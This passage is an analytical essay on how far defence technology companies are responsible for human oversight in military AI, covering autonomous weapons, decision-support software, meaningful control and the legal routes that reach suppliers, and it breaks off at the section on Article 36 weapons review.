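# The responsibility of defence technology companies for human oversight in the systems they build

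## Military AI, its suppliers and what human oversight means

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, whether in weapons or in the far larger body of work around them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, lists command and control, intelligence analysis, drones, logistics, training and routine administration among its applications. The term covers a program that predicts when a truck's gearbox will fail as well as one that identifies a tank in a video feed. Private companies develop and maintain much of this technology, and *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (Khotcholava, 2026) points out that their design decisions shape it well before any armed force deploys it.

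A supplier is a company that designs, builds, sells or maintains a military system, or a component of one such as an AI model. The buyer is the defence ministry or armed force that acquires and uses the system. Human oversight is the ability of a person to understand, direct, question and stop what the system does in time to affect the outcome. An officer who finds out a day later why a missile changed course may understand the missile fully, but had no oversight of it.

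The word "AI" causes much confusion in this field. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which takes the military as its main example, recommends that researchers, developers and policymakers avoid the word where they can and name the exact system they mean. For oversight, the most useful distinction is between weapons that select their own targets and software that recommends targets to people.

### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

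An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US government has used roughly that definition since 2012, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, adopted a similar one in 2021. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark's written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, describes an existing example, the Harpy, made by the Israeli company IAI. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles while it searches for a target and destroys itself in hitting it. After launch, it surveys a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source and explodes, without needing a link to an operator. It cannot leave set boundaries or fly past a set time. But it apparently does not abort its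 attack if people come close to the radar, and operators cannot always abort the attack remotely.

A weapon can use AI without being autonomous. Software can handle a drone's take-off, landing and navigation while a person picks the target and fires, and Enemark sees no serious ethical problem with this. Governments also disagree about where autonomy begins. When Enemark gave evidence, the British definition was much stricter than the American one. It required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and to decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. That seems to cover only sophisticated future machines, which helps explain how the Ministry of Defence could say that it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous weapons. A Harpy is autonomous by the American definition but probably not by the British one. A buyer therefore learns very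 little from a supplier's statement that its product "is not autonomous" until the supplier says whose definition it has used.

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends actions, such as targets, which a person then approves or rejects. Palantir Technologies, an American data-analysis company, has put generative AI into its defence products. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which follows the conduct of companies, armed forces have reportedly used those products for real-time operational planning and surveillance in conflict zones such as Ukraine. "Reportedly" is about as firm as the public evidence gets. Laura Bruun and Marta Bo, in SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), cite reports of AI in attacks in Gaza, Iran, Ukraine and Venezuela, and add that the number of publicly reported cases remains small. (SIPRI is the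 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, a think tank that tracks the arms trade.)

Decision-support software, unlike an autonomous weapon, cannot fire anything, but in use the difference between them can almost disappear. If an officer approves every target the software lists, the software has in effect selected the targets. Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Dutch advisory committee on international law, argues that preoccupation with autonomous weapons tends to crowd out discussion of decision support and other military uses of AI, which raise urgent legal and ethical questions of their own.

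### In, on and out of the loop

Writers often classify these systems by the human's position relative to the "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a person in the loop, the system cannot attack until that person approves. With a person on the loop, the system attacks by itself while someone watches and can override it. With a person out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation, as with the Harpy. The US directive of 2012 makes similar distinctions under other names. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and a "human-supervised" one allows operators to override it.

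All of these labels indicate only whether a person has a place in the sequence. They don't cover how long the person has to decide, what the screen shows or what happens to someone who keeps refusing. Two officers can both count as "in the loop" even if one has an afternoon, the original video and a colleague who knows the district, while the other has a few seconds to judge a coloured box around a blurred shape, with more boxes waiting.

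Boutin's analysis explains why the second officer's approval may be worth so little. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make control superficial even when it looks meaningful on paper. Speed is a separate problem, because when a system picks a target from millions of data points in a split second, the soldier who must accept or refuse the recommendation has little information a human can use and little time to consider it. More conscientious soldiers would not obviously solve this. Enemark similarly argues that people in fast and confusing situations may feel they have no choice except to trust the output. Trust given under that pressure is not evidence that the machine is reliable.

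A label can also become inaccurate when the crew changes a weapon's settings. Enemark considers a weapon whose operator can transfer a critical function to AI by flicking a switch. Such a weapon has a person in the loop during a demonstration, but perhaps not under fire, when the temptation to flick the switch is strongest. Enemark regards human control over it as less meaningful from the start, because the crew can give up that control so easily.

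### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

The loop labels settle little, so much of the international debate has been about how good the human involvement has to be. Non-governmental organisations developed and promoted the phrase "meaningful human control", the standard that people must have enough knowledge, time and power over a system to answer for what it does. Several states adopted the phrase without much agreement on what it means. Boutin records a dispute over whether people must control the weapon as a whole, the functions of selecting and engaging targets, or each individual attack. She writes that it is also unclear whether the power to approve targets or override attacks would be enough.

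Enemark proposes five indicators of meaningful human control. Control is meaningful if it covers the critical functions of selecting and firing at targets, if people can exercise it in time, if it does not rest on excessive trust in AI, if the people who hold it can fairly be blamed for wrongdoing, and if it is designed into the system. The condition about blame rules out scapegoats, people whom the organisation has picked in advance to answer for a machine they could neither understand nor interrupt. The condition about design matters most to suppliers, because a buyer can ask for a weapon that people can control, but the supplier has to build it. Enemark suggests, among other things, slowing the AI's processing so that it does not overwhelm the people who work with it.

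Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force rather than "meaningful human control". A commander can exercise judgment beforehand, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, whereas "control" suggests that someone still controls the weapon after launch. "Appropriate" also lets the amount of human involvement vary with the weapon and the circumstances, while "meaningful" suggests a minimum that every weapon must meet.

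The Harpy illustrates the difference between "appropriate" judgment and "meaningful" control. An officer who launches one at an enemy radar, knowing that it stands in empty desert, has arguably exercised appropriate judgment. For Enemark, the same weapon raises a problem of meaningful control, because it may be insensitive to morally important changes even within a short flight, such as a repair crew that might drive up to the radar. Supporters of the American wording can reply that some defensive weapons have to act faster than any person can decide, and that requiring human control over each attack would forbid them. Those who prefer "meaningful" can object that "appropriate" is vague enough to permit almost anything a commander has briefly considered.

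Neither phrase is yet specific enough for an engineer to build to. Boutin writes that meaningful human control still needs to be translated into concrete requirements. She suggests that where speed and complexity defeat direct control, the critical human decisions might shift to the earlier stages of conception, testing, acquisition and deployment, which is closer to the idea of judgment beforehand. British policy, as Enemark quotes it, refers to both control and judgement. It allows the level of control to vary with the context and holds that "the ability to exercise human judgement over their outcomes is essential".

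### Who supplies military AI

Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (SIPRI, 2026) describes the dominant role of private firms in developing, and even using, military AI. The essay draws on SIPRI's 2026 mapping of the industry. A shorter SIPRI guide, *Mapping the military AI industry* (2026), covers the variety of products, companies and relationships in this market. Many of the companies are new to it and are dealing with the law of armed conflict for the first time.

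Established arms makers, such as Harpy manufacturer IAI, build the missiles, aircraft and vehicles that use much of the AI. As demand for military AI has grown, arms makers have either developed their own AI capacity or partnered with and invested in AI companies, according to SIPRI findings reported in Al-Monitor's *US AI giants join top arms makers amid record sales* (2026).

Newer defence firms build their products around software. Anduril Industries makes drones and other military hardware and the software that runs them, while Palantir sells platforms that combine data from many sources for planners and analysts. Both companies entered the list of the world's hundred largest arms makers in *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Lopes da Silva, 2026). Anduril ranks 80th, with arms revenues of $1.89 billion, and Palantir 93rd, with $1.37 billion. They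 grew faster than any other company on the list, but together they account for less than half of one per cent of the hundred companies' $766 billion in arms sales.

Large technology companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft supply computing power, data storage and general-purpose software on which military applications can run. AI model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large general models that other suppliers can build into their own products. Katja Bego, in a 2026 paper for Chatham House, a London think tank, writes that companies of both kinds are pursuing American defence contracts and that many commercial AI firms are newly willing to explore military uses of their products. Money is one obvious attraction. *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026) puts the Pentagon's spending on the rapid adoption of new technologies at tens of billions of dollars. General models mostly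 serve intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, according to researchers cited by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Their makers' role is therefore closer to decision support than to the weapon itself.

Arms revenue is a poor guide to which supplier has the most influence over human oversight. A single product can combine a laboratory's model, a technology company's servers and a defence firm's application, and its output can lead to the launch of an arms maker's missile. The operator sees all of this as one screen, and a company that earned very little from the sale may have decided how certain the output appears when it is wrong.

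### Three rules for every attack

International humanitarian law, the law that limits how wars are fought, applies to an attack whether people, software or both carried it out. The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. States must also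 conduct a legal review of new weapons before using them.

Researchers disagree about whether software could ever apply these rules. Enemark argues that it cannot. A sensor can detect an object the size and shape of a rifle, but distinction requires judging who is carrying it and why. Proportionality is harder still for a machine because there is no common unit for comparing a human life with a military objective. Persi Paoli and colleagues think AI could improve compliance by bringing detailed proportionality assessments into command decisions. The two views are partly compatible, since a person can use an estimate of likely harm and still make the decision. The rule on precautions may be the most demanding for oversight, because a duty to cancel an attack can be met only if someone can notice that the situation has changed and can stop the weapon.

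### Two invented products

Two imaginary products will serve as examples. The first is a strike drone with target recognition. An operator marks an area on a map and launches the drone, which flies there and searches with a camera. A recognition model gives each vehicle a score, and the software labels a vehicle as a target if its score is above a set level, called the decision threshold. In one mode, the drone sends the operator a picture and waits for approval. In another, it attacks by itself, which appeals to buyers who expect the enemy to jam the radio link. A setting therefore determines whether the drone is an autonomous weapon system. A newer defence firm builds the drone and licenses the recognition model from another company.

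The other product is target-nomination software, a decision-support system that searches satellite and drone imagery for possible targets. It gives an analyst a ranked list in which each entry has a cropped image, a score and a few lines of explanation from a general-purpose language model. An officer approves or rejects every entry, and the approved ones go to whichever unit can carry out the strike. The software does not fire weapons, and a person is always in the loop. But the supplier decides how the list is ordered, how the explanations are worded and how tightly the images are cropped. If the crop is too tight, the officer will not see a school next to the target.

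## Why suppliers as well as armed forces are held responsible

An officer who approves a strike without seeing the school next to the target has made a mistake, and the supplier made that mistake likely by cropping the image tightly. Whether the supplier is responsible for it depends on what "responsible" means, and writers on military AI use the word loosely. Assaad and Hepworth (2025), in a policy brief on accountability, treat "responsible" and "responsibility" as synonyms because they are hard to separate in the literature. Conn and Bode (2025), in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, observe that people in international debates also use "responsibility" and "accountability" interchangeably, perhaps because the distinction does not translate well into French, German or Mandarin.

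### Four meanings of "responsible"

Responsibility can mean a duty to take care before anything goes wrong, answerability (the obligation to explain one's choices to people entitled to ask), blame for a particular harm, or legal liability, which allows a court to punish someone or order compensation. Devitt, in a chapter on civilian harm caused by teams of soldiers and AI, uses a similar list from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which also includes merely causing an outcome and the trustworthiness of a person or organisation.

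Blame has the strictest conditions of the four, apart from whatever a particular law requires. Devitt, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, holds that people are blameworthy if their faulty actions caused the harm or were a significant factor in it. Faults include recklessness, where they foresaw the harm and did nothing, and negligence, where they never considered a probable harm. They must also have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide. An officer with a few seconds and a cropped image may not meet any of these last three conditions.

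Suppose the supplier tested the cropped view on a group of officers, found that they kept failing to notice nearby buildings, and shipped it anyway. The supplier has failed in its duty of care even if no strike goes wrong. If a strike kills children, the supplier ought to explain its choice to the buyer and the families, and some of its managers are probably to blame. There might still be no court that could hear a case against the company, because international humanitarian law applies primarily to states.

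Keeping records does not by itself make anyone answerable. A log may show which engineer set the decision threshold, and on what date, without anyone ever having to justify the number. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, calls mistaking traceability for accountability one of the most common sources of confusion.

Some philosophers doubt that an organisation can be a moral agent, because it cannot feel guilt or shame. Devitt acknowledges this doubt but still treats military organisations as morally responsible, partly because people blame corporations and other organisations for harm. The dispute matters less for the duty of care than it seems to, because the people who run a company can have duties even if the company cannot.

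### The argument for a duty of care

The case for holding suppliers responsible is mostly a case about care in design. It can be set out in five steps:

1. The design of a system largely fixes what its operator can find out about a target, and whether the operator can refuse or stop an attack in time.
2. The supplier knows the limits of the system better than the people who buy and use it.
3. The supplier can foresee common ways in which people will misuse the system or trust it too much.
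4. Anyone who shapes other people's ability to avoid a wrongful killing, and who can foresee the danger and reduce it at reasonable cost, owes care to the possible victims.
5. Suppliers therefore owe care in design.

The fourth step is moral, and writers tend to leave it unstated. People already hold the makers of brakes and medicines responsible in the same way. Unlike a medicine, a weapon is meant to kill, but this hardly weakens the maker's obligation to people who are not its intended targets.

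The claim about design is the best supported. Bruun and Goussac, two SIPRI researchers writing on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog in May 2026, list choices by suppliers that affect whether an armed force can comply with the law: decision thresholds, levels of autonomy, training data, and how closely the tests resemble real operations. Devitt adds how engineers spend their time. If they spend most of it categorising military targets and little classifying protected objects, the finished system will not prioritise detecting those objects, and no officer can correct this from a screen. Still, the evidence supports no stronger word than "largely", because the buyer decides how many officers review the target list, how well they are trained and how many targets they must get through in an hour.

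Suppliers tend to know more than their buyers about the technology but less about how it will be used. Bruun and Bo, in their SIPRI paper on industry's involvement in armed conflict, expect some armed forces to lack the technical literacy to understand and manage what they have bought, and so to depend on the supplier's advice while they use it. According to Conn and Bode, engineers understand the technology but are less familiar with how people will use it later, and even less familiar with the law of war, while legal and political experts often know the law but not the technology. For example, the supplier is best placed to know that its recognition model performs badly in snow, but it may not know that the buyer plans a winter campaign.

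A supplier can foresee the types of failure that misuse involves, even if it cannot foresee the particular case. Automation bias is familiar enough that no company selling target-nomination software could plausibly be surprised by it. Conn and Bode point to air defence systems, which at least 89 armed forces operate and which have long included automated targeting functions. Failures involving these systems have led to civilian airliners being shot down and friendly forces being hit. A company that sells a new weapon with similar functions can learn from that history.

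### Control comes early, knowledge of the situation comes late

Conn and Bode's main contribution is to start the question of responsibility earlier. Debates about autonomous weapons usually start with a machine that has just attacked a civilian, and then ask who should answer for it. By then the system is at its most autonomous, and people have far less control over it than they had during research, design, testing and procurement. Conn and Bode would instead ask who permitted the deployment, who was responsible at each earlier stage, and how that responsibility passed from one group to the next. They want institutions to be willing to hold the early decision-makers to account as well.

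With conventional weapons there was less need for this. If a shell lands in the wrong place, Conn and Bode assume that the cause is an error by the user, an error by the developer or procurement officer, or physical damage, and an investigation can usually find out which. AI makes the inquiry harder, because its failures are difficult to predict and its internal workings difficult to inspect. The remedy they favour is a framework from a research group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, which divides a system's life into nine stages and five continuing activities and identifies the human decisions in each. (Both of them worked on it.)

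People have less control over the machine as it moves from design to use, but they know more about the circumstances. The engineer who sets the threshold can change anything about the drone but knows nothing about the village, while the commander knows the village but can change only a few settings. This is a reason to give them different duties, and it counts against any simple rule that whoever had the most control should take most of the blame. Conn and Bode, who do not propose such a rule, hold that political and military leaders must remain responsible for the use of force. They add that those leaders depend on documents and demonstrations from the earlier stages to know what they are using.

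Khotcholava, writing for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research in October 2026, concludes from the same observation about early design choices that states need a shared framework for responsible behaviour by industry. The institute's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, still in development, extends the concern to maintenance and support after delivery.

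### Responsibility gaps and many hands

Philosophers had doubts about blaming developers long before the current systems existed. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), started from the common view that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict its behaviour. That condition is harder to meet when a machine learns from experience, because its behaviour no longer follows from rules a programmer wrote. If it causes harm, the manufacturer and the operator may both truthfully say they could not have predicted it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what they do.

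Robert Sparrow applied a similar thought to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If a truly autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, three parties might be blamed. The programmers could not foresee the machine's choice, and if they warned the buyer of the risk, responsibility passes to whoever used the weapon anyway. The commander did not control the choice. The machine cannot be meaningfully punished. Sparrow argued that fighting justly requires someone who can be held responsible for each death, so it would be wrong to use the weapon. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with Sparrow, opens with the magazine's statement that AI already directs weapons "with minimal human oversight".

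Both arguments protect suppliers at most from blame for particular outcomes they could not predict. A supplier that cannot predict which vehicle its model will misidentify can still measure how often it misidentifies vehicles. The supplier also knows that the model is unpredictable and can disclose this. The gap is widest for machines that keep learning in the field. A supplier can avoid much of it by freezing the model before delivery and testing every update, so it should answer for a decision to permit learning in combat.

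A second difficulty arises even when machines are perfectly predictable. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say that any one of them is responsible, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Helen Nissenbaum, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), found the same problem in software, where teams write separate modules and companies build on one another's code. Those involved in the strike drone include the people who labelled the training images, the company that licensed the model, the firm that built the aircraft, the official who accepted the test results, the commander and the operator, and each may have behaved reasonably well. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, describes responsibility as spreading across designers, operators and policymakers while the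 law still assumes capacities for judgment that AI lacks.

Devitt expects society to punish operators after an incident because it wants someone to be accountable, while the people who create, deploy and maintain the systems face little accountability. The operator then becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. Devitt also calls such operators "cooked apples", good soldiers whom an institution has put in an untenable position, as opposed to the "bad apples" who kill civilians deliberately. The phrase builds on work by the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that armed forces tend to treat civilian deaths as accidents or individual crimes when many result from standing rules and procedures. Crawford criticises military organisations, but the same reasoning applies to a default setting that a company has installed on every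 officer's screen.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for avoiding a responsibility gap. Under the "tracking" condition, a system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people in the circumstances. Under the "tracing" condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it and who understands both what it can do and why others might hold that person responsible for its effects.

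Tracking would require the strike drone to hold back when a child walks up to the target vehicle, because the commander would regard the child as a reason to hold back. A model that recognises only vehicles cannot do this. Tracing can fail even when many people are involved. With the target-nomination software, an engineer may understand the model but have no idea of the strikes that follow from its scores, while the officer understands the strikes but takes the scores on trust, so neither has all the necessary understanding. The supplier can close much of this gap by training the officer in how the model fails, or by putting people who have done the officer's job on the design team. Adding a second officer to approve the first one's decisions would not help much if both know equally little about the model.

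### Politics, ignorance and competition

Many people in defence would object that elected governments, not firms, should set military policy. According to Blanchard and Bruun's SIPRI essay on regulatory capture, states also welcome industry's advice on international rules but have stressed that governance decisions "should remain the sole prerogative of states". A company that builds its own view of acceptable warfare into a product exercises power that voters did not give it. This issue also arose in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over restrictions on Anthropic's models.

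Most of what a duty of care requires does not interfere with government policy. A wider image crop, an accurate error rate and a working stop button all help a government carry out the policy it has chosen, whereas a display that hides uncertainty takes part of that choice away. Blanchard and Bruun make a related point about rule-making: formal control over a decision does not guarantee an independent decision if policymakers lack the knowledge to engage with industry from "a position of informed authority". The objection that elected governments should set policy is stronger against design choices that are themselves policy choices. For example, a high decision threshold misses more enemy vehicles, while a low one endangers more civilians. A company has no special standing to decide that trade-off, so it should show the buyer the consequences of each setting and let them choose. Whether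 the company may refuse to sell is a separate question, and the objection has little force when the buyer is not an elected government.

Suppliers can also argue that they do not know how customers will use their products. Armed forces keep operations secret, and a company that trains a general-purpose language model may be several contracts away from any strike. Bruun and Goussac give this argument some support, because they hold that compliance with the law depends on how and where people use a system as well as on the system itself. A well-designed product can still contribute to a violation if the user deploys it in conditions it was not designed for.

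The duty should therefore vary with what a supplier can reasonably find out. The drone maker knows that its product will attack vehicles. The model provider may know only that a defence firm is a customer, but it can ask what the firm is building and report what it has and has not tested. Suppliers are also less likely to be uninformed after delivery because, as Bruun and Bo note, many AI products will need constant monitoring, updates and refinement by the supplier during use. On Devitt's account, people who lacked information escape blame unless their own actions kept them uninformed. That exception would cover a company that preferred not to ask.

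The claim that another firm will build a system anyway is sometimes true, but it is relevant only to whether refusing would achieve anything, not to how a company should design a product it has decided to build. People who make the claim often add that it is better for a conscientious supplier to win the contract than a careless one, which makes sense only if the conscientious supplier then takes more care. But a bidder that spends six months testing whether officers notice errors may lose to a rival that spends the time on a faster demonstration. A company can do little about this alone, which is a good argument for common standards, such as the framework Khotcholava wants, and for buyers who score bids on oversight.

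### Whether sharing responsibility dilutes it

Commanders have traditionally answered for what their forces do, and some officers and lawyers fear that holding suppliers responsible too will weaken that accountability. A commander could say that the software recommended a strike, while the company could reply that a human approved it. Bruun and Goussac share part of this worry. "Lawful by design" is the aim of building systems that armed forces can use lawfully, and they want it to strengthen legal compliance rather than dilute or obscure it.

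Holding one party responsible need not reduce another's responsibility, because each may have a separate task. If a strike drone hits a bus, the commander may be fully answerable for sending the drone down a road that buses use, and the supplier fully answerable for concealing that its model confuses buses with military trucks. The supplier's failure excuses the commander only to the extent that relying on the supplier was reasonable, which it would not be if the commander had skipped the training or ignored a warning.

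In practice, organisations do use shared responsibility to avoid blame. Chateigner proposes making specific roles accountable for specific decisions, testing systems against benchmarks the developer has not seen, and setting stricter conditions for riskier deployments. Chateigner examined eight documented cases from 1988 to 2025 and asked what would have happened if these safeguards had been in place. Each safeguard addressed a kind of failure found in the cases, but none was enough by itself. Any safeguard looks better in hindsight, so this is modest evidence that the measures would work next time. But naming the responsible people before deployment takes little effort and makes it harder for a commander to avoid responsibility.

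### Control set before launch

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) raises a more technical objection in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, arguing that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can guide or override after launch. If he is right, suppliers may not always be obliged to give the operator a live picture and a way to stop the attack.

Wood compares the weapon to a thermostat. Someone who sets a thermostat to 72 degrees controls the temperature, although the thermostat does not respond to that person's moral reasons. If a sick colleague who needs a warmer room visits and the person forgets to change the setting, the person has been forgetful but has not lost control. Likewise, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air is criminally negligent but still controls the gun. Wood therefore thinks that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition demands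 too much. International law does not require a weapon to respond to reasons, Wood says, because weapons do not make decisions.

Wood's concern is the "policy loop", in which people set the rules the weapon will follow, not the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. The user can limit the area, the time, the ammunition and the types of target. In one of Wood's examples, a weapon that identifies tanks by radar, sound and vibration can tell them from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A responsible user would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when tanks may be in the field but farmers almost certainly are not. Wood adds that requiring direct human control over each attack would forbid anti-missile defences and cast doubt on ordinary area weapons.

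This is persuasive as an account of control, but it depends heavily on the supplier. The user can keep the weapon away from bulldozers only after learning that it mistakes them for tanks, and the user will normally learn this from the supplier's tests, or from the buyer's own tests if the buyer has the skill to run them. Wood says that the people deploying a system must know its limitations, assumes that developers and states are acting in good faith, and excludes systems that learn during use. Control set beforehand therefore shifts the supplier's duty away from the live display and towards testing, disclosure and settings that reliably hold, since nobody would be there to notice if the drone's time limit failed.

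The argument also weakens as circumstances become less predictable. A tank column in an empty desert at night will probably look much the same an hour later, but a street will not. The duty to cancel an attack when the situation changes is hard to meet with limits chosen before launch, unless those limits are very tight. Wood accepts that more distance in space and time calls for more extensive precautions. Testing can partly establish how much distance a given weapon can tolerate.

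### "Lawful by design" and the danger of relying on suppliers

If early design matters so much, it seems natural to require suppliers to build in compliance. The core idea of *Responsible by Design*, the 2025 report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is that ethical and legal compliance must be part of development from the earliest stage. "Lawful by design" is the legal part of this idea. Bruun and Goussac find growing agreement on it among states, but much less clarity about what it involves. It could mean translating legal texts into code that constrains the system, carrying out legal reviews and risk assessments during design, or holding companies to certain standards.

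Bruun and Goussac support considering the law at the design stage, but they warn that states may come to place too much trust in suppliers to do this. They give three reasons why that would be a mistake.

Many suppliers do not appear to have the legal expertise to translate the Geneva Conventions into technical requirements or testing standards, and few companies advertise it. Companies may also give compliance a lower priority than states must. Demand from buyers could change this, but some important suppliers are small start-ups that may not be able to afford the lawyers.

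Bruun and Goussac also argue that nobody can engineer compliance into a product. The phrase "lawful by design" treats the law as a technical problem with a solution, but the legality of an attack depends on the system, how people use it and the circumstances. They note that a system with sound built-in limits might still be involved in a violation if people use it in circumstances it was not designed for, in an environment beyond its operating limits, or without understanding it. Even if the target-nomination software had a wide crop, a cautious threshold and excellent explanations, an officer could still approve a strike on a market because the market was empty in the previous day's image.

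States are ultimately responsible for respecting international humanitarian law, and buying a product does not transfer that obligation to the supplier, however the product is labelled. Bruun and Goussac therefore want states to remain able to check suppliers' claims independently, through their own or trusted third-party testing, legal reviews, and contracts that require suppliers to disclose legally relevant information. States should also turn their legal obligations into guidance that companies can use.

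None of this releases suppliers from the duty of care. A buyer that tests everything still benefits from an honest supplier, and Bruun and Goussac themselves trace part of the danger to an agenda that puts design at the centre of compliance while leaving industry's responsibilities undefined. Bruun and Bo describe armed forces that lack the technical knowledge to manage their systems without the supplier. These buyers are the most likely to rely on a supplier's assurances and the least able to check them. They should still verify independently, but this will be hard for them, at least for some years. It is reasonable to expect a supplier to disclose more when its customer is less able to check its claims, although the supplier has a commercial incentive to disclose less. States and companies are still discussing how to divide the work, and SIPRI hosted a closed dialogue between them on 9–10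 September 2026.

### Schwarz's doubt about responsible military AI

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that this whole effort has the right aim. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, an essay published in Ethics & International Affairs in September 2026, Schwarz accepts that work on responsible design and on the life cycle of AI is important, but argues that it largely concerns legal requirements, and that what is lawful is not always ethical. A phrase as loose as "responsible AI" may therefore weaken ethical thinking about new weapons. In Schwarz's view, asking what would make an instrument of violence legally compliant displaces the question of whether current conduct is likely to lead to a more violent future.

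The essay traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin *re* (again) and *spondere* (to pledge), and takes being responsible to mean answering to someone. It describes responsibility as a relation between people, in which the person who uses force regards everyone affected as human and not as an abstract recipient of violence or a data point. By that standard, a supplier that meets its specification has answered to the buyer, but nobody has answered to the people in the satellite image, who usually have no way to ask. According to Devitt, the Edinburgh Declaration also treats responsibility as a relation and includes the question of to whom each party is responsible, so opponents of military AI are not the only ones who hold this view.

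Schwarz had made a broader version of the criticism a year earlier in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), which argued that ethics had "taken a leave of absence" as AI became part of the basic infrastructure of armed forces. Schwarz told Computer Weekly that companies with products to sell and policymakers captivated by AI's potential were drowning out calls for restraint.

Defenders of responsible design can answer that officers are already approving targets from lists like these, and that a wider crop may save people in the next strike whatever one thinks about the future of war. They can add that Schwarz's question is very hard to answer for a single product, because nobody can say with much confidence whether one more target-nomination system will lengthen or shorten a war. Both replies are fair, but the five-step argument still has a weakness because it begins after someone has decided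 to build the system. Better displays and fewer errors might make commanders comfortable with many more attacks. If the software halves the proportion of mistaken strikes and the buyer then carries out four times as many strikes, twice as many will be mistaken. A supplier can at least estimate the pace of attacks that its product would make possible, and consider that before it agrees to build.

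## Working out which legal duties reach the supplier

A supplier's duty of care in design is mostly a moral duty, and international law provides few ways to enforce it. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) examines the British position and concludes that hardly any international rule requires a private business to design only AI that armed forces can use lawfully. Companies are not parties to the Geneva Conventions, the 1949 treaties at the centre of international humanitarian law, so the duties in those treaties fall on states.

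In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed, by 159 votes to two, that international law applies throughout the life cycle of AI in the military domain. But the resolution applies the law only to "matters governed by it", and very few rules of war govern design. A company would not break international humanitarian law by building a targeting model that no state could lawfully use.

An article common to all four Geneva Conventions requires states to respect the law and to "ensure respect" for it. Lawyers disagree about whose respect a state must ensure. On the narrowest reading, a state answers only for its own forces and others under its control. A broader reading adds everyone within its jurisdiction, including companies, and the broadest, which the International Court of Justice has endorsed, adds other states. The UK takes the middle position. *Military AI and Common Article 1* (2026),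 on the legal blog Opinio Juris, does too, at least for companies, and argues that states should take reasonable measures to ensure that technology companies do not contribute to violations. Even on that reading, a company gains only the duties that the state imposes on it, though a state that does nothing may itself be at fault.

Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that a state is already responsible if it fails to ensure during development or procurement that a system complies with the state's obligations. Sari and Evans think existing law is less strict. They argue that the UK may develop and possess an AI system it could not lawfully use, unless an arms control treaty forbids it, and so has no duty to prevent industry from doing the same. This disagreement matters more to a ministry's lawyers than to a supplier's,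 because both sides place any such duty on the state.

The supplier's lawyer therefore has to look for less direct routes.

| Route | Does it bind the company? | Does it cover design? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of new weapons | No, it binds the state | Yes, but only for weapons, means and methods of warfare, and only once a state is involved |
| Criminal liability for aiding a war crime | Yes, through national law; the International Criminal Court can try only individuals | Only if the design work assisted a later crime |
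| Attribution to a state that directs the company | No, it makes the state answerable | Very little |
| Export licensing | Yes, if the product needs a licence | Indirectly, as evidence of likely use |
| UN Guiding Principles and OECD Guidelines | No | Their passages on the law of war concern armed conflict, not peacetime design |
| Montreux Document | No, it restates duties that exist elsewhere | Mainly services during conflict |
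| EU AI Act | Not for exclusively military systems | It would, without the exclusion |
| US product liability | Yes, unless the contractor defence applies | Yes |

### Legal review comes late or not at all

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is the closest thing in the law of war to a rule about design. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

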